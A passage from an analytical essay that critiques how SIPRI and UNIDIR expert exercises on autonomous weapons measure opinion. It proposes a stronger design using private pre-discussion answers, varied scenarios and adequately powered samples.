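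The number of participants also affects how precisely an exercise can measure expert opinion. If SIPRI had drawn its 22 participants at random from all experts in the field and they had split evenly on a ban, support across the whole field could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 71%. With 198 participants, as in UNIDIR's exercises, the range would be about 43% to 57%. But neither institute chose participants at random, and inviting more of the same kind of expert would not correct a biased selection.

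### What a stronger exercise would need

A stronger exercise would give several groups the same invented weapon, enemy and mission. Participants would write down their answers and reasons privately before the discussion, then answer again afterwards. Some groups would answer twice without discussing the case, so that the organisers could distinguish the effect of discussion from the changes people make anyway when asked the same question twice.

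The organisers would also change one fact at a time. For the loitering munition on the road, they could start with tanks, no civilians, a working radio link and rule-based software. Changing each of those four facts separately would bring the total to five scenarios. These would not test SIPRI's finding that combinations of features worry experts more than single features do. Adding every pair of changes would require six more scenarios. No group could discuss all eleven carefully in a day or two, but the organisers could give every group the basic case and divide the other ten among the groups, in a different order for each.

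This would take more people than SIPRI had. Suppose that losing the radio link reduces support for an attack from 70% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the organisers would need about 93 people to judge the attack with the link and another 93 to judge it without. That single comparison would take nearly all of UNIDIR's 198 participants. If the same people judged both versions, fewer than 60 might be enough, provided that losing the link turned about a quarter of them against the attack and only one in twenty in favour of it. But they would notice what had changed and might adjust their answers to look consistent.

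The compendium supplies some of what such an exercise needs, including a basic case that users can change gradually. But Persi Paoli and colleagues' eight-step plan for running an exercise does not include collecting private answers before the group discussion. Adding this would take a few minutes and a sheet of paper per person.

The organisers should then publish how many people from each profession gave each answer. UNIDIR asked its participants in 2020 and 2021 to rate how much the target, the environment, the risk to civilians and other factors had influenced them, but Persi Paoli and colleagues do not report the ratings. Published numbers would also let institutes combine their results, if they used the same scenarios and the same form. They may have to, because few people have the necessary technical or military knowledge of autonomous weapons, as Verdiesen and Dignum point out.
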